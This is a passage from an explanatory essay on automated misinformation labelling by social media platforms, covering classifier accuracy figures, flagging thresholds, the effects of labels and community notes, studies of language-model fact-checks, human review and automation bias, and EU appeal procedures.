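| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% at most |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its software missed nearly half of the violations. YouTube's software caught 15 of every 10,000 violations, yet its accuracy was 98.9%, the same as if it had flagged nothing. The implied share of posts that were violations is (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision), assuming that each platform calculated all three figures on the same posts.

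On that assumption, about 96% of the posts behind TikTok's figures broke its rules. The share among ordinary TikTok posts is far lower, so the company probably tested its software mostly on posts it already suspected. A recall of 93.8% on such posts is little evidence of how well the software catches violations that nobody noticed. Snapchat reported an accuracy of 84%, a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, but these cannot all describe the same posts, because the last two would imply an accuracy of at least 88%. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, likewise concluded that the platforms' new reports were still unclear and hard to compare.

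According to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Meta demoted posts in the EU 8,982,386 times because of fact-checks in the first half of 2025, and software made 78% of those demotions. Fact-checked misinformation accounted for 88% of all demotions Meta listed. Users complained 207,579 times, and Meta lifted 9,303 demotions, or about one for every thousand it had imposed.

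The one-in-a-thousand figure doesn't measure the error rate because, as Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, many people whose posts a platform wrongly restricts never appeal, and some groups appeal more readily than others. To measure precision, somebody has to judge a sample of the flagged posts again. Meta's report has no such precision figure for its misinformation demotions.

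The report gives an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated removals that Meta later reversed. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For posts on Facebook alone, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%, Spanish at 20.6% and Italian at 23.1%. These figures cover all policies and leave out demotions. Meta cautions that some reversals do not correct an error and that some errors are never reversed. The higher rate for Italian than for Slovenian may reflect more mistakes or just more complaints.

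### Weighing a flagged truth against a missed falsehood

To choose a threshold, a platform has to decide how bad each kind of error is, as well as estimate how often each occurs. Davy links precision to users' freedom of expression and recall to their safety. The two errors often harm different people, since a wrong flag hurts the poster and anyone who would have benefited from reading the post, while a missed falsehood hurts those who believe it.

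Suppose a post has probability *q* of being false, flagging a true post does harm *F*, and missing a false one does harm *M*. Flagging the post does less harm on average than leaving it alone when *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F*, so the platform should flag it when *q* is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. It is 80% if a wrong flag is four times as harmful as a missed falsehood, and 20% if a missed falsehood is four times as harmful as a wrong flag.

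In the earlier example with a million posts, about 80% of the posts scoring above 0.95 were misinformation, compared with 25% of those between 0.8 and 0.95 and 5% of those between 0.5 and 0.8. A platform that considers missing a falsehood and flagging a truth equally bad should flag only the top group. It should also flag the middle group if it considers missing a falsehood more than about three times as bad as flagging a truth, and the lowest group only if it considers it about 20 times as bad.

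Some people will object to any such exchange rate. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a cut-off of 91%. That seems too strict for a note that only adds information to a post, and perhaps not strict enough for silencing someone, because *F* depends heavily on what the platform does with a flag.

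*M* is very high for some posts in a health emergency. A post that recommends drinking bleach to cure an infection could put a reader who believes it in hospital the same day. Wrongly flagging a few warnings about bleach does much less harm, because doctors and health agencies repeat the same warnings elsewhere. A platform could reasonably flag posts that have only a small chance of being dangerous, especially if a person reviews them quickly.

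This reasoning doesn't apply to every claim about a new disease. Early in an outbreak, a true post that contradicts official advice may be extremely valuable, so *F* rises too. The estimate of *q* is also least reliable then, as Facebook's removal of posts calling COVID-19 man-made showed. Clegg later said that uncertainty had driven the company's pandemic decisions and that in hindsight they were too strict, according to KSFO's *Meta Exec*. A low threshold makes sense for specific claims whose danger doctors already understand, but uncertainty is a reason to raise it for open questions.

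In an election argument, the balance usually favours leaving posts up. Suppose a candidate's supporters claim that the governor's tax rise cost 10,000 jobs. If the claim is false, the governor's campaign has the money and motive to rebut it publicly. If it is true and the platform flags it, voters lose information they may want to consider, and an apology after polling day will come too late to help them. The mistake also helps the governor. A thousand wrong flags would be a nuisance if they were spread evenly across the parties, but could amount to a private company interfering in the vote if they all fell on one party's supporters. Platforms therefore have good reason to compare error rates between parties before an election, even if the total number of errors is low.

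Defenders of stricter enforcement can reply that a lie may also permanently damage an election. A convincing fake recording of a candidate that appears the night before the vote leaves no time for a rebuttal, so *M* rises as polling day approaches. *F* rises too, because there is equally little time to correct a wrong flag on a genuine recording. Setting a low threshold for sending such posts to a human reviewer, and a much higher one for restricting them automatically, would reduce both risks.

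An election post that gives the wrong polling date is more like the bleach post than the argument about taxes, because anyone can check the date, the harm is specific, and nobody's political opinion depends on it. How serious a labelling error is therefore depends more on the claim than on whether the subject is health or politics.

Public opinion offers some guidance on how to weigh catching false posts against wrongly catching true ones. In a Danish survey of 3,046 people from November 2024, reported by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 69% agreed that social media companies should do more to moderate posts containing false claims, even if this limits users' ability to speak freely, and only 9% disagreed. But about two in three rejected the idea that the companies, which currently set the thresholds, are the best judges of what to moderate.

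## Choosing what happens to a flagged post

A wrong flag does little harm if it only sends a post to a human reviewer, but a lot if it removes the post. Platforms have five main ways to act on a post they believe is false, and often combine them.

| Action | Effect on the person who posted | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Loses the post, and sometimes the account | Cannot see the claim or judge it |
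| Demotion | Keeps the post but loses part of the audience, often without knowing why | Mostly never come across the post, and don't know they missed it |
| Warning screen | Keeps the post, behind a cover | Have to click before they can see it |
| Label | Keeps the post, with a public verdict such as "False" | See the claim and the verdict together |
| Context note | Keeps the post, with an explanation attached | See the claim and the reasons for doubting it, usually with a source |

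Suppose a platform wrongly flags the woman's true post about lead in her town's water. If the platform removes it, her neighbours will not learn about the test results from her. Demoting the post could have nearly the same effect and is harder to notice, since she may conclude that nobody was interested. A warning screen or a "False" label lets curious neighbours still read the post, though many will believe the platform. A note that links to the water company's denial probably does the least damage, because the neighbours can compare the denial with the leaked results.

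Labels that look alike can have very different consequences. Outside the United States, Facebook demotes posts labelled "False". Neither X nor Meta automatically reduces the reach of a post that receives a community note, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025).

### One verdict, thousands of posts

Platforms usually apply these actions to many posts at once. After a fact-checker rates a post, matching software applies the same rating to the copies it finds, including new uploads.

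Matching lets a small number of fact-checkers keep up with a viral hoax, but it also repeats their mistakes across many posts. In March 2020, about 4,000 fact-checking articles led to about 40 million warnings on Facebook. If one in 50 of those articles had been wrong (a hypothetical rate), about 800,000 posts would have received undeserved warnings.

These mistakes are also usually less scattered than a classifier's false positives, because one wrong verdict affects everyone who makes the same claim at once. If the claim is that a company hid its test results, a wrong verdict comes close to suppressing one side of an argument. Matching can also catch people who repost a fake picture to debunk it, because the picture is the same.

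Withdrawing a wrong verdict removes the labels but does not restore the audience the posts lost. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) studied posts on X for which users had written notes. On average, half of the reposts these posts got in their first 36 hours came within about six hours. Withdrawing a wrong label the next day is therefore too late to reach most of the people who would have shared the post.

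### What warnings do to belief and sharing

In 2021 and 2022, Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT ran 21 online experiments on fact-checkers' warnings, with 14,133 Americans. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarises the experiments. Participants looked at true and false headlines, and a randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false ones. In ten experiments, participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and in the other eleven they said whether they would share them.

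The warnings reduced belief in the labelled falsehoods by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%, compared with a group that saw no warnings. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Martel and Rand suggest that such people may still recognise a particular headline as false, or worry that sharing it would hurt their reputation. The results come from survey answers, and people may behave differently in their own feeds. The warnings also appeared only on false headlines, so the experiments measured the benefit of correct labels but not the harm from wrong ones.

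In *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, Blanchar and Norris (2024) tested "disputed" tags on Donald Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. Their results led them to question whether such tags work on falsehoods that have already spread widely.

Warning screens probably work partly because they are inconvenient. During the 2019 European election campaign, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party (*Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, 2022). Fact-checks reduced sharing by about 45%, whether users had to see them or could choose to. Each additional click needed to share a statement also reduced sharing substantially. But an extra click gives the reader no information about whether a post is true, so it would presumably also deter people from sharing true posts.

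Labelling an image as AI-generated can also weaken people's belief in the claim it implies. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, belief fell by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, which is a small effect. A charity that illustrates a true story with an AI-generated picture could lose some credibility this way.

### Posts that carry no label

Warnings on some false headlines can make the unlabelled ones more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, explain this with a model of a reader who reasons correctly from incomplete information. Suppose the reader thinks a headline is equally likely to be true or false, and believes that fact-checkers examine 40% of headlines and label every falsehood they find. Of 100 headlines, 50 are true and have no label, 20 are false and labelled, and 30 are false but unlabelled. The reader should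 think an unlabelled headline has a 50 in 80 chance of being true, or about 63%. If fact-checkers really examine only 2% of headlines, the correct figure is just over 50%, so the reader will trust unlabelled headlines too much.

In one experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw a "disputed" tag on six of the 12 false headlines. The tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average for the untagged false headlines in that group rose to 0.229. Both effects were small, but more than a fifth of the participants who were asked about the untagged headlines thought fact-checkers had verified them.

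In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, they would have considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines carried a large red "FALSE" stamp, that figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped ones and rose to 36.2% for the unstamped ones. Across all the false headlines, it still fell to about 21%.

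If both effects stayed the same size, labels would increase the total sharing of falsehoods whenever a platform labelled fewer than about a third of them. Real platforms probably label far fewer. In Wack and Warren's sample from X, only 3.3% of the posts that users had questioned displayed a note. But the implied truth effect should shrink when readers know that few posts get checked, and participants in the second experiment knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines.

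Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect disappeared, and even slightly reversed, when they also stamped "TRUE" on headlines that had been checked and found true. People became a little less willing to share headlines without a stamp. This would disadvantage the woman with the leaked test results, since fact-checkers are unlikely to examine her post. Stamping true posts would also give the platform and its fact-checkers more influence, because they would be certifying truths as well as marking falsehoods.

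### Notes on X and fact-checks on Facebook

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) used data from X to study what people do when they see a correction in their feeds. They followed 40,078 posts for which users proposed notes between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these posts, over the 48 hours after its note appeared, with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose notes never appeared and whose engagement had followed the same course until then.

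| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The figures for a post's whole life are much smaller because most people had already seen the post before the note appeared.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues estimated a larger effect. They analysed 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in reposts after a note appears with the change over the same period for similar posts without a visible note. They estimated that notes reduced reposts by 62.0%. This estimate covers only the first 12 hours after a note appeared, and the data span a longer period than those used by Slaughter and colleagues. Notes had become more effective over time, from a reduction of about 25% in the programme's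 first month to about 70% after 21 months. Half the notes took more than 18 hours to appear, so Chuai and colleagues doubt that notes did much to reduce the total number of reposts.

Notes also made authors more likely to delete their posts, raising the odds by 103.4%. If 10% of authors would have deleted a post anyway, about 18% would do so after a note. Some of them presumably accepted the correction, and others may have wanted to escape hostile replies. If the note was wrong, either reason could lead an author to delete a true post, even though X never decided to remove it.

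*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), a review, cites a study with less favourable results, in which users gained followers and likes after receiving a note.

Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, studied how fact-checks by the French news agency AFP affected stories on Facebook between December 2021 and June 2023. According to Indicator, one of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at AFP throughout and collected data on 944 false or doubtful stories. The team compared stories that AFP checked with similar ones that its journalists considered but did not check. Fact-checks more than doubled deletions and reduced circulation by about 8%, with the whole reduction coming from stories rated "False". The 8% is more comparable to the 11.6% that Slaughter and colleagues found over a post's whole life than to their 46.1%, because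 it measures a story's overall spread. Facebook both labelled and demoted posts rated "False" during this period, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from readers' own choices.

### When a language model gives the verdict

An early experiment suggested that AI fact-checks could do readers more harm than good. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Some saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, some saw fact-checks written by people, and some saw neither. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about 13.

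The researchers measured discernment, the gap between the share of true headlines and the share of false headlines that people believed. Human fact-checks widened this gap by 18 percentage points, but the AI verdicts did not widen it. When ChatGPT labelled a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When its verdict on a false headline was "unsure", belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took this to mean the story might be true.

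That model is long obsolete and could not search the web. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) used GPT 5.1 with web search in two experiments with 705 Americans. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot by giving each different instructions and news sources, though both had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. They used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

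The chatbots correctly classified 80 to 91% of the true headlines and 85 to 91% of the false ones. The table shows the average change in trust in each experiment.

| Verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
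| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Participants rated each headline twice, with a required conversation in between, so some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected them to.

The chatbot's politics made little difference. The main exception was that true headlines favouring the other side gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant. People will accept a correction from a source they disagree with, which is encouraging if the chatbot is right, but a slanted chatbot could also mislead people on both sides. Attributing a label to AI may add to the risk. He and colleagues report that *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) found that among people with little trust in news organisations, warnings attributed to AI reduced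 trust more than warnings from other sources.

### More speech or a penalty

Defenders say a label adds to public debate. The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that, where there is time, the remedy for falsehood is more speech, not enforced silence. A labelled post stays visible, and its author can reply. The platform or fact-checker also has a right to express an opinion. *Americans’ Perspectives on Online Media Warning Labels*, which reports a US survey, suggests that warnings may limit deception without impairing free speech.

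Critics answer that the label is often only the visible part of a punishment. In *Facebook Fact-Checkers Are Stifling Open Debate* (2021), the journalist John Stossel accepts that some users spread lies but argues that "partisan" fact-checking cannot solve the problem. On Facebook, "False" ratings could also reduce an account's reach and income. A newspaper adds speech when it prints a rebuttal next to a columnist's article, but it does more than that if it also moves the column to the back page and stops the columnist's pay.

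One way to separate the two is to ask whether the post would lose reach even if nobody read the label. When Facebook demotes a post, it loses reach whether or not anyone reads the label. When X displays a note, the post loses reach mostly because readers see the note and decide not to share the post, which is what the defenders mean by persuasion. The distinction is imperfect because feeds tend to favour popular posts. When readers stop liking and reposting something, the platform's software may show it to fewer people who have never seen the note.

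The embarrassment of being publicly corrected could also be a penalty. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* cites evidence that notes attract more negative, angry and disgusted replies to the posts they correct. But lasting damage to an author's following seems to be rare. Bobek and Pröllochs (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, tracked the daily follower counts of 2,142 X accounts around 3,516 posts and found no meaningful decline after a note appeared. They included only accounts with more than 500 followers, and a teacher with 80 followers, most of them colleagues, might feel the embarrassment more.

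The more-speech argument therefore works well for a note that cites sources and carries no automatic penalty, but poorly for Meta's older combination of label, demotion and lost income. A platform could drop the penalties in order to rely on the argument, but it would also lose any reduction in spread that comes from demotion.

### Do people censor themselves afterwards?

Lawyers call it a "chilling effect" when people avoid saying things they are allowed to say because they fear punishment. If labelling has this effect, we would expect users whose posts are labelled to post less afterwards or avoid the subject.

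In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change on X. They followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, and compared them with accounts whose posts had proposed notes that X never displayed. After a first note, the number of original posts changed by −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%), which makes a large average drop unlikely. They also found no significant change in the number of political posts. The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand, as judged by a GPT model, then posted 10.2% more than expected.

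This is the most direct evidence available, and it does not show a general chilling effect, but it has important gaps. The researchers could not include accounts since deleted or made private, so they would have missed anyone who left X because of a note. They also could not see people who read notes on other users' posts and decided not to post themselves. They did not separately test people who received incorrect notes, who matter most to the free-speech argument. And because X does not automatically demote posts with notes, its users have less to fear than Facebook users outside the United States.

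The evidence from Facebook is harder to interpret. Cagé and colleagues found that users became less likely to share misinformation after fact-checkers reviewed a story they had posted. The users may have learned to be more careful, or they may have become afraid of the penalties, in which case they may also have stopped sharing true stories that looked doubtful.

There is therefore little direct evidence for or against self-censorship. Only the platforms can run an experiment to test for it, by randomly leaving the penalty off some flagged posts. Once reviewers had identified the posts flagged by mistake, researchers could compare how much the users behind them later posted about the same subject, with and without the penalty.

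### Whether labelling harms or protects democratic debate

Critics worry most about who decides what is true. He and colleagues point out that only a few companies have the resources to build and run large language models, so only a few can steer them towards particular "truths". They also found that a model's mistakes changed people's minds across party lines, which makes this more worrying. A thousand local newspapers will probably make different mistakes, and readers can compare the papers, but if one model checks posts for hundreds of millions of people, the same mistake can reach all of them.

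Another concern is trust. When Zuckerberg ended Meta's American programme, he said that fact-checkers had "destroyed more trust than they have created", but Indicator notes that he gave no evidence. Martel and Rand found that warnings work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. This does not refute his claim, because someone can accept a verdict about one headline and still resent the people who issued it. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure trust in platforms and news over several years, with and without labels.

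Labelling could also silence minorities whose experience has not yet reached official sources. Patients who notice a rare side effect, or residents who report police violence in a neighbourhood that journalists seldom visit, may be right long before a fact-checker can find a source to confirm their claims. An automated system would have even less evidence to use. At most, a careful platform can leave their posts alone or say that nobody has confirmed the claim.

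Defenders reply that unchecked falsehood does the same kinds of damage. Citizens cannot judge a government if they are wrong about what it has done. Falsehoods can also silence minorities. A Haitian parent in Springfield, Ohio, would hardly have felt free to speak at a public meeting during the bomb threats that followed the false story about pets. According to Indicator, viral hoaxes have returned since Meta ended its American fact-checking. In MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*, Rand argues that the main problem with professional fact-checking is its limited capacity, not bias or overreach. At the programme's height, one of Meta's central partners could review only about 125 stories a month.

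If labelling ended, companies would still decide which posts to recommend, and a system that favours engagement can give a hoax millions of readers. An unlabelled feed is therefore not neutral, as some critics claim it is, but this does not justify giving companies a second hidden power. A public note with sources at least lets people see and dispute what the platform has done. Because secret demotion prevents this, it is the hardest of the five actions to reconcile with open debate, even though people often describe it as milder than removal.

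These experiments recorded what people believed, shared or deleted, mostly over minutes or weeks. None measured the quality of democratic debate, so the larger argument still depends mainly on political judgement.

### What the public would do

*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* describes a survey experiment in which 2,564 people acted as moderators. They saw invented cases of election denial, opposition to vaccines, Holocaust denial and climate change denial. The cases differed in details such as who had posted, how many followers the account had, whether the user had posted misinformation before and how much harm followed. Respondents then decided whether to remove the post and whether to punish the account.

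Most respondents preferred stopping harmful misinformation to protecting free speech. They were more likely to remove a post or suspend an account if the misinformation had severe consequences or the user was a repeat offender. The account holder's identity, party and number of followers made little or no difference. In all four kinds of case, Republicans were less willing than Democrats or independents to delete posts or penalise accounts.

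The researchers told respondents what the misinformation had led to, whereas real moderators have to act on posts that are only probably false and whose consequences are unknown. The results therefore support strict treatment of proven, harmful falsehoods, but they are much weaker evidence of what people would accept when moderators might act on a true post by mistake.

Milder measures have support in both parties. Rand and colleagues surveyed thousands of Americans in 2023, and 80% said platforms should try to reduce the spread of harmful misinformation. The share was 93% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. MIT Sloan reports that a similar share supported warning labels from independent fact-checkers.

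## Keeping people in charge through review and appeal

Platforms and fact-checkers often answer complaints about automated labelling by saying that the software is only an aid. In the workflow they have in mind, software ranks posts by how much they need attention, and a trained person reviews those near the top and decides what to do. The platform then tells the user what it did and why, and the user can appeal. If all of this works, a wrong flag wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time but doesn't harm the user.

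### Software that only ranks claims

Full Fact, the British fact-checking organisation, makes tools that come close to this ideal. On a typical weekday they process about a third of a million sentences from newspapers, broadcasts, podcasts, social media and records of parliamentary debates. A classifier sorts the sentences by type of claim and drops those that nobody can check, such as predictions. Full Fact says this cuts hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands. Other programs tag each claim with its topic and speaker and score it for "checkworthiness", an estimate of whether it is worth a fact-checker's time. Every morning, the fact-checkers see the highest-scoring claims, grouped by topic.

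A human fact-checker then chooses a claim, traces its figures to their source, asks the speaker for a reply where appropriate, and writes an article that colleagues review. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes a case in which the software flagged a misreported study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and got a newspaper to correct its coverage too. After Full Fact publishes a check, matching software searches for repeats of the claim, and staff may then ask an MP or an editor for a correction.

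Full Fact never asks its models whether a claim is true, because, it wrote in February 2025, no model could answer that reliably. That reason had weakened by early 2026, when Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with one another. But the arrangement has another advantage, which doesn't depend on how good the models are. If the software ranks a true claim first, a fact-checker looks into it, finds that it is true and moves on. Full Fact's ranking doesn't affect what anyone sees, so nobody loses any audience in the meantime. Meta went beyond using its classifier as an aid. It used the output to fill a queue for fact-checkers, but also to demote the Duterte video while it waited in that queue.

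### What a reviewer needs

Human review is a safeguard only if reviewers have enough time to check each post. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 58,500 posts out of a million. One reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need 4,875 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. At 30 seconds each, the job would take about 12 weeks, but 30 seconds is too short to find out whether a water company knew about lead in the pipes. If a platform lowers its threshold for flagging posts without hiring more reviewers, they have to check each post less carefully.

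Reviewers also need evidence beyond the score. Suppose a reviewer sees the woman's post about lead, with its capitals and exclamation marks, next to a score of 0.73. The score adds almost nothing, because it is based on the same capitals. To judge the post independently, the reviewer would need the leaked test results and the company's response, and ideally would form a first opinion before seeing the score.

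Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the software safely. A reviewer who clears a flagged post may well be blamed if it later causes a scandal, but if the reviewer confirms a wrong flag, often only the person who posted will notice. If managers also judge reviewers by speed, or by how often their decisions match the software's, reviewers who want to keep their jobs have good reason to agree with it.

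Even a reviewer with all these advantages can only correct the posts that the software selects. Suppose supporters of the Orange and Purple parties each publish 100 false posts, and the software sends reviewers 80 of Orange's but only 40 of Purple's. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they will still label twice as many Orange posts as Purple ones. Review protects true posts from being wrongly labelled, but it doesn't correct the software's uneven selection. To detect that imbalance, reviewers would also have to judge a random sample of the posts that the software skipped. Full Fact's tools partly allow for this, because its fact-checkers can search everything the software monitors, including claims that it ranked low.

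### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one should question it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Training seems to help, but even experts made many more mistakes when the suggestion was wrong.

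People don't always defer to automated recommendations. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child welfare hotline whose software had miscalculated some of its risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could consult other information about the family, which probably helped them notice when a score looked wrong.

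Neither study involved misinformation, and moderators usually have less training than radiologists and less information than the call workers. Direct evidence on moderators is scarce, but it suggests that they at least sometimes overrule the software. YouTube says in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by its systems every quarter, though this does not show how many more they should have cleared.

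### Spring 2020, when the reviewers went home

When YouTube lost many of its reviewers during the pandemic, it let software remove many videos that no person had checked, even though it knew that some of them broke no rules. Limiting enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
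|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Tubefilter (2020) puts first-quarter removals at 6.1 million, while TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million, which fits better with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. The figures for reinstated videos come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), software was the first to detect 95% of the videos removed in the second quarter.

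People appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but an appeal became twice as likely to succeed. The most natural explanation is that a larger share of removals were wrong, though it is hard to say how much larger. The 161,000 reinstated videos are 1.4% of removals, which is a minimum because many people with a good case never appeal. Applying the 50% success rate to every removal would give 5.7 million mistakes, which is surely far too high because people whose videos plainly broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

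YouTube changed both who made the decisions and how strict they were, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. It says it accepted lower accuracy in certain sensitive areas, such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled, but it does not list misinformation among them. It also softened the effect on users by not issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for most removals that nobody had reviewed. The episode therefore provides little evidence of how often software mislabels false claims. It does show that reviewers had been protecting many legitimate videos, and that appeals restored only some of them once the reviewers were gone.

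By September 2020, YouTube was bringing back more reviewers. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", Tubefilter reported. In a later quarter, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube removed 9.1 million videos, received 369,398 appeals and reinstated 46,372 videos, equal to about 13% of the number of appeals. That is half the pre-pandemic rate, but the drop could reflect weaker appeals as well as better decisions.

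### Notice and appeal under EU law

YouTube's appeals system was voluntary in 2020. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act now requires large platforms to offer a similar system with three stages. Suppose the woman who posted about lead lives in Belgium, and a platform demotes her post as misinformation.

When a platform restricts a user's post, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it and the law or platform rule it relies on. It must also say whether software detected the post or made the decision, and how the user can challenge it. The article covers demotion as well as removal, so in principle users should be told why a post was demoted. It is less clear whether the article covers a note or label that doesn't affect a post's reach, because such a label arguably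 isn't a restriction.

Under Article 20, a user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must handle the complaint promptly and fairly. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and it can't be made by automated means alone, even if software made the original one. People who reported a post that the platform left up can use the same procedure. Complaints about demotions based on fact-checks seldom succeed. In the first half of 2025, Meta lifted about one such demotion on Facebook in the EU for every 22 complaints it received.

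If the platform rejects her complaint, Article 21 lets her take it to an independent dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to accept the outcome. She can also go to court at any point, though few people would do that over a demoted post.

### What the dispute bodies decide

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that the centre overruled the platform in 59% of the cases from April 2025 to March 2026 where it could review the content. But more than half of those cases were about hate speech, and the results for misinformation look very different.

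| Type of dispute | Decisions after reviewing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Content left up, all policies | About 2,160 | 63% |
| Misinformation left up | 310 | 31% |
| Content removed, all policies | About 590 | 52% |
| Misinformation removed | 12 | 0% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In the misinformation cases that the centre reviewed, nearly everyone complained that a platform had been too lenient. The centre agreed with them in 96 cases out of 310. It upheld all 12 removals, which does not support the idea that platforms often remove true posts as misinformation. But 12 is a very small sample. Even if one such removal in ten were wrong, 12 randomly chosen cases would contain no errors about 28% of the time.

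The table also leaves out most of what platforms do about misinformation. The centre began accepting disputes about warning screens and demotion only in March 2026, the last month of the period, and the results for removals may not apply to those measures. Later reports should be more informative.

A more basic limit is that appeals are much better at catching mistakes in how a rule is applied than mistakes in the rule itself. The centre decides whether a platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights. It does not rule on whether the policy was wise. If it had existed in March 2021, it might well have upheld Facebook's removal of a post calling COVID-19 man-made, because the post broke Facebook's announced rule.

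Users may also win a dispute without getting anything. Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user in 88% of all its decisions, but most of those rulings were defaults, issued because the platform had not supplied the content. In account suspension cases, the centre received the content from Meta in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes. Platforms do not consistently report whether they have carried out its decisions. In March 2026, a media development organisation complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to talk about Russian missiles. The centre decided that the video should be removed, but it was still online in mid-April.

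The process is also slow: a decision takes 65 days on average, and the user normally complains to the platform first. That may be acceptable for someone who wants a photograph or an old account back, but it is far too late for a post about the news.

### A suspension during early voting

On 17 October 2026, the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, held a national day of action to encourage early voting in the US midterms. At about 1:30pm Eastern Time, at the height of the events, Meta suspended the coalition's main Instagram account. In a letter to Zuckerberg, the No Kings Coalition (2026) says the account became visible again at 3:03pm, after a public outcry, but that its administrators could not get back in until 5:41pm, more than four hours after the suspension.

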